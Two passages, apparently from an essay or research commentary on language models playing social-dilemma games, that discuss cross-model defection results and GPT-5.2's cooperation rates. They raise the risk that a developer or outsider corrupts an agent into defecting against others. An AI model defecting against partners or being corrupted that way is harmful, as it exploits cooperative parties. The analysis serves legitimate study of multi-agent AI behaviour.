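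A game can reveal a danger even when current agents don't act on it. If an agent gains by defecting, a developer who trains it for profit or an outsider who corrupts it has a reason to make it defect. Cobben and colleagues found some evidence that cooperative models are vulnerable to defection by others. When different models played each other, results were six percentage points worse on average than when each played itself, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

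This reply can be tested, because incentives should at least predict which games produce more cooperation. The evidence is mixed. Models did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because mutual defection is so much worse in Chicken. But cooperation should also be more common in the stag hunt, where it is a best reply to a cooperative partner, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it never is. Five of the 15 models did the opposite. GPT-5.2, for example, cooperated in 59% of the prisoner's dilemma stories and 31% of the stag hunts. It may have avoided whichever option sounded more reckless, which can be the cooperative one in a stag hunt.
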